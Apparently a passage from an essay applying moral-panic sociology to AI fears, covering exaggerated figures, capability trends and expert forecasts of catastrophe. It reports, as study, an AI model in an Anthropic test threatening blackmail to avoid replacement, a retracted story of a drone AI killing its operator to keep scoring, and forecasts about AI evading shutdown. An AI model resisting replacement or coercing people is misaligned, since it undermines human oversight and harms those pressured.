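The reaction to a danger partly shapes the crime figures and opinion polls usually used to compare the two. Police, officials and editors decide what to count and how to describe it, and their decisions change when a subject becomes alarming.

*Policing the Crisis* gives several examples. Police who form a squad to look for a crime will find more of it, and a worried public reports incidents it would once have ignored. Officials can also move incidents between categories. In its report for 1972, the Metropolitan Police listed "snatchings", thefts in which somebody grabs a bag and runs, in a table of violent crimes. A year later it described them as thefts in which the victim is neither threatened nor injured. In 1973 the recorded numbers of robberies, muggings and snatchings in London all fell, while other thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing,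 rose. Hall and colleagues were careful not to allege a conspiracy, but they wondered whether the police were now recording as ordinary theft some incidents they would have called muggings at the height of the scare. If so, the figures would have risen and fallen with the alarm, regardless of how many crimes were committed.

A poll is meant to measure the reaction, so it is not a flaw if its results change with the level of alarm, but it matters whose reaction it captures. In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues argue that British newspapers habitually claim public support for their own campaigns, and that politicians respond to this supposed public opinion, whether or not the public shares it. A researcher who accepts the newspapers' claim may mistake the views of a few hundred journalists and politicians for those of the whole country. The *Daily Mail* poll did question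 members of the public, but it came after weeks of heavy coverage of muggings, and some respondents may have been repeating what they had just read.

Alarm can also change the harm itself. Hamilton recounts Young's point that some people are rarely victims of crime because they go to great lengths to avoid it. A woman who is too afraid to go out after dark will not appear in the figures for robberies at night. A researcher who calls her fear irrational because women like her are rarely robbed at night mistakes a result of her fear for evidence against it. Young also objected to judging people by average rates, since a poor district may have far more crime than the national average, and its residents may be right to worry more than most people. Alarm can increase harm too. David and colleagues discuss Young's suggestion that people whom everyone treats as dangerous may become so over time,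 in which case a reaction that was excessive at first becomes proportionate later.

Records are still useful, because researchers can often work out whether an alarm has distorted them upwards or downwards. If an alarm leads the police to record more crime, and the records still show no increase, crime probably didn't rise. An increase recorded during an alarm is harder to interpret, and the figures for London muggings show such an increase. Researchers can also use records that are less sensitive to alarm. Officials can reclassify a theft more easily than a death, and a survey that asks a random sample of people whether anyone has robbed them will pick up crimes that nobody reported. Hamilton argues that police figures and victim surveys together give reasonably accurate estimates for certain offences. Because the two sources have different faults, agreement between them is stronger evidence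 than either alone.

### Reality or the analyst's picture of it

Better records would not satisfy Simon Watney, who wrote in 1987 about the reaction to AIDS. Garland reports him as objecting that sociologists who call a reaction disproportionate are comparing it only with their own representation of reality, not with reality itself. On this view, the alarmed public and the sociologist have different pictures of the danger, and power and interest decide which prevails.

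Some pictures of a danger are more accurate than others, even though nobody can judge a danger without forming one. If all pictures were equally accurate, the stories of satanic child abuse could not have been false, and nobody could have corrected them by investigating. Watney's objection would also apply to the people raising an alarm, who would have no better claim than the sociologist to be describing a real danger.

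Garland separates the empirical questions from the moral ones. He thinks a sociologist can find solid ground "or something close to it" on how often something happens, how much damage it does, and even how great a risk it poses. But he regards moral disagreement, about how wrong it is and how much outrage it deserves, as largely unavoidable.

The murder of James Bulger illustrates the division. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys led the two-year-old away from a shopping centre in Bootle, near Liverpool, and battered him to death. The case became a symbol of everything that had gone wrong with Britain, including a supposed new "breed" of violent children. Cohen points out that very few children kill other children and that the number was not increasing. Those figures are a good reason to reject the idea of a new breed, but they can't show that people felt too much horror at the murder, because,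 as Cohen also observes, the rarity of the crime was part of what made it so horrible.

A writer who calls a reaction excessive needs to say which kind of excess he means. If people believe a crime is ten times as common as it is, he can show them the figures. If they know the figures and are angrier than he thinks they should be, he has a moral disagreement with them, which research into the crime rate may not settle.

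Philip Jenkins's change of mind about child pornography is the best evidence that the empirical half of the comparison can contradict what the analyst expected. By his own account in *Beyond Tolerance* (2001), he had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were "vastly overblown", and as a libertarian he thought that criminal law should keep out of personal morality. He planned to write a book debunking the alarm, but what he found online changed his mind. If analysts only ever compared a reaction with what they already believed, he would have written that book anyway.

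Garland tells the story to make a less flattering point about the field, which is that sociologists rarely diagnose a moral panic when they share the moral concern behind it. On his reading, Jenkins had come upon something that exceeded even his tolerance. The two interpretations are compatible. Jenkins learned that there was a great deal of such material, which somebody with different values could have confirmed. He also found it worse than most people imagine, which is partly a moral judgement. If he had learned that something he considered harmless, such as smoking cannabis, was far more common than he thought, he could have remained calm.

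Jenkins could check his belief because the material existed and he could look for it. Some dangers can't be checked this way. Hamilton notes that Goode and Ben-Yehuda partly accept an objection by the sociologist Sheldon Ungar. They agree that nobody can determine the objective threat from certain conditions, but they think it can be determined for most.

### Keeping the concept without the verdict

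Some sociologists have responded to these difficulties by loosening or removing the criterion. Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, object that researchers who set out to expose a reaction as misguided have already assumed that it is. They want researchers to first study how an alarm developed, with as much detachment as possible, and only then judge whether it was appropriate.

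For the first stage, Rohloff and Wright draw on Norbert Elias, a sociologist who traced how western Europeans came to restrain their own violence over centuries, as states took control of the use of force. Rohloff and Wright treat a moral panic as a brief and partial reversal of this process. People believe that a danger is growing and that the state is failing to contain it. They identify less with the group they blame and accept treating it in ways they would normally think uncivilised, as when vigilantes pursue suspected paedophiles. This could happen whether or not the danger had grown, and Rohloff and Wright say in a note that the concept doesn't require a disproportionate reaction.

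In their version, a researcher may or may not find that a reaction is excessive. This removes the circularity but, like the neutral use of "panic", it also makes the label far less reassuring. A critic who wanted people to worry less would still need a standard of proportion, and detachment alone doesn't provide one.

Sean Hier's revision goes further and treats panics as flare-ups of a process that goes on all the time. Rohloff and Wright explain it with his example of alcohol. Public campaigns urge each of us to drink responsibly and present the drunk driver as the person we must not become. Usually the pressure is on individuals to manage their own conduct, and the dangerous other remains abstract. In a moral panic, particular people come to fill that role, and everybody else demands protection from them. Hier does not want to judge whether the reaction is right or wrong. His approach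 could be used to study how campaigners come to hold AI companies responsible for a danger, but not to argue that the campaigners had gone too far.

Critcher resists this. He worries that almost any topic could count as moral regulation, and he considers assessing claims about social problems a core function of social science. A sociologist who declined to assess such claims could describe the satanic abuse scare and a campaign against real child abuse in detail without mentioning that only the campaign concerned abuse that was actually happening.

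Slačálek (2018), in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics"), concludes that proportionality cannot be judged scientifically. He wants sociologists to rethink disproportionality, and also consensus, because in a divided society each faction can start its own panic through its own media. A scholar can still show that a particular figure is false or that a supposed danger does not exist. But if Slačálek is right, the claim that a reaction to a real danger was too large would be a moral or political opinion, and the scholar's expertise would give it no special authority. Garland takes a similar view of outrage, but he is more confident that sociologists can measure risks.

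In a remark that Garland records, Young suggested that moral panic analysts should see a reaction as proportionate to the anxieties it expresses, not to the conduct it condemns. For mugging, this would mean the public's anger was too great for the number of robberies but about right for its unease over race, youth and the state of the country. An analyst could then call the reaction excessive in relation to muggers without treating the people who shared it as foolish.

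The underlying anxieties are difficult to measure. Paul Rock, whom Garland cites, warned that they raise the same problems of evidence as the original danger. If an analyst's only evidence of great anxiety is a great reaction, the two will always match, so saying that they are in proportion adds nothing. Surveys about people's other worries might provide independent evidence of the anxieties, but not of the danger. A man may be unusually angry about burglars because he is afraid of losing his job, but burglaries in his street may also have doubled.

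## Signs of exaggeration that can be checked directly

Goode and Ben-Yehuda maintain that researchers can find out empirically whether people have exaggerated a threat, even a real one. Their main defence of the disproportionality criterion is that exaggeration leaves signs that anyone can check without first working out how large the danger is. Suppose a campaigner says a drug killed 10,000 people last year, when coroners recorded 200 deaths from it. She has exaggerated fiftyfold, and people can agree on that even if they disagree about how much 200 deaths should worry them. An observable sign like this is an indicator of disproportion. It offers a possible way out of the circular argument, because a critic can show that the figure is false without assuming that the danger is small.

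Hamilton sets out the four indicators that the pair proposed in answer to Waddington:

- Exaggerated figures: people inflate the scale of a problem. In the 1980s, American campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished or were abducted every year. Critcher records that Congress passed two laws on missing children before journalists began attacking such claims in 1985.
- Fabricated figures: people invent numbers, or the cases behind them. Early in the twentieth century, American newspapers and novels described gangs who kidnapped country girls and forced them into prostitution. Congress passed a law against the trade in 1910, although Goode and Ben-Yehuda write that nobody ever turned up a single case.
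- Neglect of equally harmful conditions: one problem gets far more attention than another that does as much damage or more. "Road rage" killed a couple of dozen American motorists a year and drew more public concern than drunk driving, which killed about 16,000.
- Concern that changes while the danger does not: people grow more frightened of something that is no worse than before. Americans' fear of crime, for instance, has risen at times when crime was falling.

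The indicators differ in how much a critic must know about the danger. A critic can show that a figure is false just by checking it. To show that concern has grown while the danger stayed the same, the critic must know whether the danger changed, but not how large it was. To show that people neglect an equally harmful condition, the critic must know how harmful both conditions are, and the indicators were supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

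A figure can be hard to check when the people it counts are hidden. In 2000, Congress declared that traffickers brought 50,000 women and children into the United States every year, and it set up 42 task forces to find them. Goode and Ben-Yehuda report that more than six years later the government had found very few victims. A charity in Dallas spent a year alerting hospitals, police stations and shelters, and found three victims. Goode and Ben-Yehuda conclude that sexual slavery is virtually nonexistent in the United States. The evidence suggests that officials had no good basis for the figure of 50,000. But traffickers hide their victims, so the cases investigators find give only a minimum. The true number could be far below 50,000 and still far above what the task forces found.

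Goode offered further clues in a 2008 article, parts of which reappear in the second edition of *Moral Panics*. He treats all the clues as hints rather than proof. The press or rumour may spread atrocity stories that turn out to be untrue. People may present a rare bad outcome as the typical one, or not bother to check whether terrible things are really happening. Other clues are overheated words such as "plague" and "wildfire", bills that would suspend ordinary constitutional rights, and activists who attach their own causes to the alarm.

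Some of these signs bring the circularity back, because nobody can interpret them without knowing how serious the threat is. "Plague" is hyperbole for a drug that few people take, but accurate for the disease itself. Emergency laws are also ambiguous, because governments pass them in real emergencies too. A false atrocity story is better evidence, because an investigator can discover that the victims never existed. Yet false stories also spread about real horrors. During the First World War, British newspapers printed false stories of German soldiers cutting off the hands of Belgian children, but German troops did kill thousands of Belgian civilians in 1914.

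### LSD in the 1960s

Goode applies his clues to the American alarm over LSD. In 1966, the chairman of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called the drug the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. In March 1967, the journal *Science* published a report by Maimon Cohen and two colleagues that LSD damaged the chromosomes in human white blood cells, and the news spread nationwide. Goode calls the study shoddy and thinks any responsible reporter could have learned this by phoning an expert on its methods. In 1971, Dishotsky and colleagues published a careful, detailed refutation, which received far less attention.

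In another story, six young men took LSD, stared at the sun for hours and went blind. A Pennsylvania official responsible for services to the blind had made it up. Newspapers also reported that people on LSD were jumping off buildings because they thought they could fly. As Goode complains, editors and reporters failed to ask how many users, or what proportion of them, did such things.

He then turns to alcohol, which also makes some drinkers hallucinate or believe they are invincible, and which irrefutably harms unborn children. Alcohol did not provoke outrage on the same scale as LSD did in the 1960s. The one difference he grants is that people distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable drinking but regarded any use of LSD as wrong.

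The case shows that many Americans held false beliefs about LSD that made the drug seem more dangerous than the evidence warranted. The neglect of the refutation is more revealing than any single error. If editors print frightening findings and ignore reassuring ones, a careful newspaper reader will overestimate the danger even if every report she reads is accurate. Once she learns how editors choose stories, she should lower her estimate.

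How far she should lower it is less clear. Undamaged chromosomes don't show that LSD is safe for people's minds, and Goode thinks much of the fear had little to do with bodily harm. Commentators at the time worried that young people would abandon work and middle-class morality for a psychedelic view of the world. But when Goode calls the concern disproportionate, he is comparing it with the drug's *physical* threat. The chromosome studies, whatever they found, would have been irrelevant to a mother's fear that her son would drop out of college. That fear may also have been exaggerated, since very few users adopted the psychedelic worldview, but showing this requires different evidence.

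### Inflated figures about AI

Some warnings about AI have used bad figures. In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of technology, gave a widely watched talk called *The AI Dilemma*. They said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans going extinct from our inability to control AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced this claim to a 2022 survey and pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which humans survive.

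Harris and Raskin badly overstated their evidence by presenting the view of half of 162 volunteers as the view of half of all AI researchers. But Mitchell's correction couldn't show what the other researchers believed, and they might have been more or less worried than the volunteers. In a later survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something as bad. Harris and Raskin's figure therefore turned out to be not far off.

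A bigger error appeared in *Empire of AI* (2025), in which the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. The blogger Andy Masley noticed that this couldn't be right, because each resident would be using less than a glass of water a day. Hao acknowledged the mistake, which came from confusing litres with cubic metres.

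Masley could show that the figure was wrong without any theory of how much water a data centre ought to use. Even with the figure divided by a thousand, the data centre might still have used about as much water as everyone in the district, in a country with a long drought. Local people had begun campaigning against it in 2019, six years before the book came out, so they can't have been relying on Hao's figure.

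A false figure discredits only the opinions that rest on it. Anyone who turned against data centres because of the Cerrillos comparison has reason to reconsider, but the error is not evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe, since that fear had nothing to do with water.

### Experiments reported as events

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone scored points for destroying missile sites. When its human operator kept ordering it to hold back, it killed the operator. The story spread worldwide in early June. The air force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. News organisations reported the denial within days, whereas the refutation that Goode cites came four years after the chromosome study,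 and few people heard about it.

Like the story of the six blinded men, this was an atrocity story about something that never happened. But the colonel added that the air force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. A system trained only to maximise its score may well learn to get round anyone who stops it from scoring. Whether engineers can reliably prevent this is a technical question that the retraction doesn't settle.

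A headline can also make a test look like a real incident. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional firm. The testers supplied emails implying that the firm would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. *TechCrunch* reported in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". It explained in the article that the firm was fictional, but anyone who read only the headline could have thought that the model was threatening Anthropic's own staff.

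Goode's clue about rare outcomes presented as typical applies here. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and reported the next month that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. Even so, a staged test is evidence. Carmakers crash cars on purpose to learn what would happen on the road. Reporting a crash test as a motorway accident would mislead readers about the number of accidents, but the test's findings about the car's safety would still hold.

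### Exaggerated reassurance

A search for exaggerated alarm will miss falsehoods that make people too calm. Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe how the Japanese army forced women, mainly Chinese and Korean, into prostitution in the 1930s and 1940s, and how the Japanese government denied it. They contrast this case with the American "white slavery" scare, in which campaigners alleged an atrocity that hadn't taken place.

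Some reassurances about AI are also false. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, mentioned the worry that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can explain why they give the answers they do. It asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Researchers had not resolved it and are still working on it. This error matters far more than the one about water in Santiago to anyone judging whether engineers would notice a dangerous system before releasing it.

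A reassuring figure can also be accurate but incomplete. In August 2025 Google announced that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Critics, including the engineer Shaolei Ren, objected that Google had left out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Even a complete figure for one prompt wouldn't be enough for a town to work out how much water a nearby data centre will use.

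A list of one side's mistakes is poor evidence of a panic, because both sides have made bad claims and journalists write so much about AI that a diligent reader could find plenty of both false alarms and false reassurances. A fairer test would be to check a random sample of claims about AI and count how many of the errors overstate the danger and how many understate it. If nine in ten overstated it, a critic could reasonably say that public discussion was biased towards alarm, and that people who got their opinions from it should discount them. However, the sample could include only claims that can be checked, which would exclude "AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction".

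A researcher doing this could sort the errors by kind. *Meth and Moral Panics, Part Two*, a post on the drug history blog Points, distinguishes mistakes about how common a problem is, how new it is, how much harm it does and how it compares with other problems. It adds mistakes of classification, where people notice something real but misunderstand what sort of problem it is. Luccioni and LaCroix in effect allege a mistake of classification when they write that the AI panic targets a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection" of commercial software. Today's systems are commercial software, but people who fear a catastrophe are mostly thinking of future systems, so a critic can dismiss their fear as fiction only if he has reason to think that nobody will build the systems they fear.

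### Comparing AI with other dangers

The neglect of equally harmful conditions is easiest to test when the harms can be measured in the same unit, such as litres of water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres of all kinds directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023. The country's golf courses use around two trillion litres a year, about thirty times as much, yet few people protest against it. So AI's water use probably gets disproportionate attention at the national level. But companies have built many more data centres since 2023, and a national total doesn't show where wells are running low. Jock Young objected to judging people's fear of crime by average crime rates for the same reason, that averages hide local differences.

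The danger of an AI catastrophe is much harder to compare with other dangers. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A critic might answer that nuclear war is the more serious danger and that concern about AI distracts people from it. There is evidence about the danger of nuclear war, since thousands of warheads exist and historians have documented several near misses. But to rank AI below nuclear war, the critic also needs an estimate of the danger from AI, and that estimate is what people disagree about.

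### Rising concern and rising capability

For a while, concern about AI seemed to be growing while the danger stayed the same. Public concern jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although the company had built it from a model that finished training early that year. Much of the change that winter was that more people had noticed the technology. Points calls it a "novelty error" when people discover an old problem and mistake it for a new one.

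However, people who become alarmed at an old danger may have been too calm before. Cigarettes were no deadlier in 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that they caused lung cancer, than they had been ten years earlier. Smokers who became alarmed that year were reacting to better information. So even if the danger from AI had not changed since 2022, rising concern could mean either that people now overestimate it or that they used to underestimate it.

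AI has changed a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

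Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate, a doubling roughly every seven months, means growing just over threefold. Projecting that earlier trend forward from March 2025 gives a time horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours is nearly four times as long, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, had already put growth at tenfold a year. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no sign of that yet.

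Other measures show a trend in the same direction. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a clear acceleration on several metrics, beginning around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR has since found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

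People exaggerate these results as well. The radio station Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. The length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled, but a model that manages two-hour tasks isn't obviously twice as good as one that manages one-hour tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the benchmark covers software engineering. AI progress has also become harder to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones as models improved.

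Correcting all this would still leave a steep rise in what AI systems can do. Coast FM reported that METR's results had turned the mood among people who follow AI "from feverish to panicked". That mood was a response to a measured change. Rising concern is a sign of panic only if the danger has stayed the same, and a critic can't assume that while the systems are improving this fast.

Growing capability doesn't prove that the concern is justified either. Companies might learn to control their systems faster than they improve them, and the danger could then fall as capability rises. Someone who had expected this progress had no reason to become more afraid when it arrived, because their estimate of the danger should already have allowed for it. A critic can also argue that finishing long software tasks has little to do with escaping human control. The critic may be right, but persuading anyone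 will require evidence about what AI systems can do.

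## Estimating a harm that has not happened

Hall and colleagues could count robberies, but nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe, and that absence is poor evidence of safety. If the annual chance of a catastrophe had been one in fifty since ChatGPT came out in 2022, the chance of getting through four years without one would still have been 92 per cent. At one in a million a year, it would have been almost 100 per cent, so the record hardly helps anyone choose between the two figures. AI systems have also changed so much that the early years are a poor guide to the next ones.

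The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that nobody can judge proportion in the usual way for hazards of this kind. As Cavanagh (2007) explains in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, Ungar contrasted moral panics, in which powerful people define the problem and experts back them up, with disputes over risks such as nuclear power, in which rival groups make contradictory claims that nobody can resolve and institutions pass the blame around. Because the feared event always lies in the future, no observation can verify the fear, so Ungar concluded that it makes no sense to call it exaggerated. He also complained, as Hier (2002) reports in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, that researchers measure public alarm by press coverage or new laws when they lack direct evidence of it, such as boycotts or protests.

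If Ungar is right about proportion, nobody can say whether fear of an AI catastrophe exceeds the danger or is proportionate to it, or whether people who feel no fear are complacent.

Garland replies that Ungar's contrast between panics and risks "can be overdrawn". He would like moral panic scholars to borrow from research on risk, which has examined in detail how perceived danger relates to actual danger. But he accepts that disputes over proportion are hard to settle when they concern a potential threat and not just the number of muggings.

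Ungar's argument would also rule out estimates that engineers make routinely. In 1975 an American government study put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. There were few accidents to count, so the study combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. A review in 1978 found that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the next year a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The estimate was still meaningful enough for people to criticise it and learn from its faults. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI system escaping human control, so researchers have mostly asked people how likely they think it is.

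### Asking AI researchers

The most widely quoted figure comes from the same survey of 2,778 researchers that nearly confirmed Harris and Raskin's claim. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15 per cent of those invited replied. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

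A critic who says a member of the public is panicking because she puts the risk at 5 per cent has to explain why at least half of these researchers put it at least that high. The critic could answer that the researchers are wrong too, since knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Critics use the Distraction Argument against the movement, but the researchers' estimates could be right even if that argument is fair. A more serious problem is that people who already feared AI may have been more willing to reply. This kind of self-selection can have a large effect. Before an event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the same question,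 and their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent. The organisers attributed the difference from the survey's result partly to who had chosen to attend, though they had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced since 2023.

The 2023 figures are also old for this field. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent were in favour. The two surveys may be compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

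Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But people can favour that policy for reasons unrelated to extinction.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The 10% figure is twice the researchers' median. This result adds little to the survey, because the models learned from text that people wrote, quite possibly including articles about the survey.

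### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted events accurately over short periods. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could earn money for persuading others.

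The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13 and 12 per cent. Few people changed their minds after months of argument. Individual estimates varied far more than the medians suggest. Even without the people who answered zero and the highest and lowest 5 per cent, estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent.

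Forecasts for the near future were much lower. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent and the chance of extinction at one in a million.

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But across all the questions neither group was clearly more accurate, and the institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-run risk. The errors about AI are a reason to trust the superforecasters' low figure less, but the results overall don't justify replacing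 it with the specialists' figure.

In 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive debate. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them work together for eight weeks. Neither group changed its estimate much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

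The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups, which was roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point. The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would make life drastically worse or end it for much of humanity. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might occur.

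The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked for separate estimates under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent under slow progress and 1 per cent under rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 per cent.

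| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
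| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Worried group, 2023 debate | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 debate | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 10% |

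How a study defines the harm matters as much as the probability it reports. The median expert on the same 2026 panel gave a 62 per cent chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public was less alarmed on this question, putting the chance at 35 per cent. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) reports that 272 experts saw a more than 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. These outcomes include any financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds next to the other studies.

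Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people mean different things by "doom". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure depends on that condition, he may not be the most pessimistic of the three. If he thought there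 was a 90 per cent chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would certainly prevent the disaster, his overall estimate would be 7 per cent.

### Can anyone trust these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways of estimating such a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past cases resembles AI closely enough. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and a survey of the sky, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that nobody can check how accurate a person's judgement is on events this rare.

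It is hard to tell from forecasting scores who is better at judging tiny risks. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If the event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance loses 0.0001 points and someone who gave it 0.001 per cent loses practically nothing, although the first estimate is a thousand times the second. It would take a great many such questions to tell which forecaster was better. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars can't show how well they judge tiny risks either.

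How a question is asked can also change people's answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of AI causing extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was a few per cent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the typical answer fell below one in ten million. People whose answers depend that heavily on the form of the question probably had no settled estimate. Specialists have thought about the subject for longer, but many have read the same few published figures, which may be one reason 5 per cent comes up so often.

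The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government that ignores estimates of the risk still assumes one. If it lets companies build ever more capable systems, it is acting as if the risk were below the level at which it would stop them. This is true, but that level could be quite high if stopping them would mean giving up a great deal. Some precautions are also worth taking at almost any plausible level of risk, and those are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But for a measure with large drawbacks, such as halting the industry, the government has to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify it, even if it never puts a number on that risk.

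Distrust of the numbers also weakens the charge of panic. If nobody can know whether the chance of harm is one in ten or one in ten thousand, nobody can know that someone who fears one in ten is too afraid. A critic could still say that this person is surer of the figure than the evidence allows, but the same criticism would apply to anyone who is certain that the risk is negligible.

### The case for a small risk

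In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society but will take decades to do it. Their case doesn't rest on the weakness of other people's estimates. Before a hospital or a power company can rely on a new system, staff have to test it, regulators have to approve it and managers have to reorganise the work. These steps are slowest where mistakes can kill people, so people should have time to see a system fail on a small scale before they trust it with anything larger.

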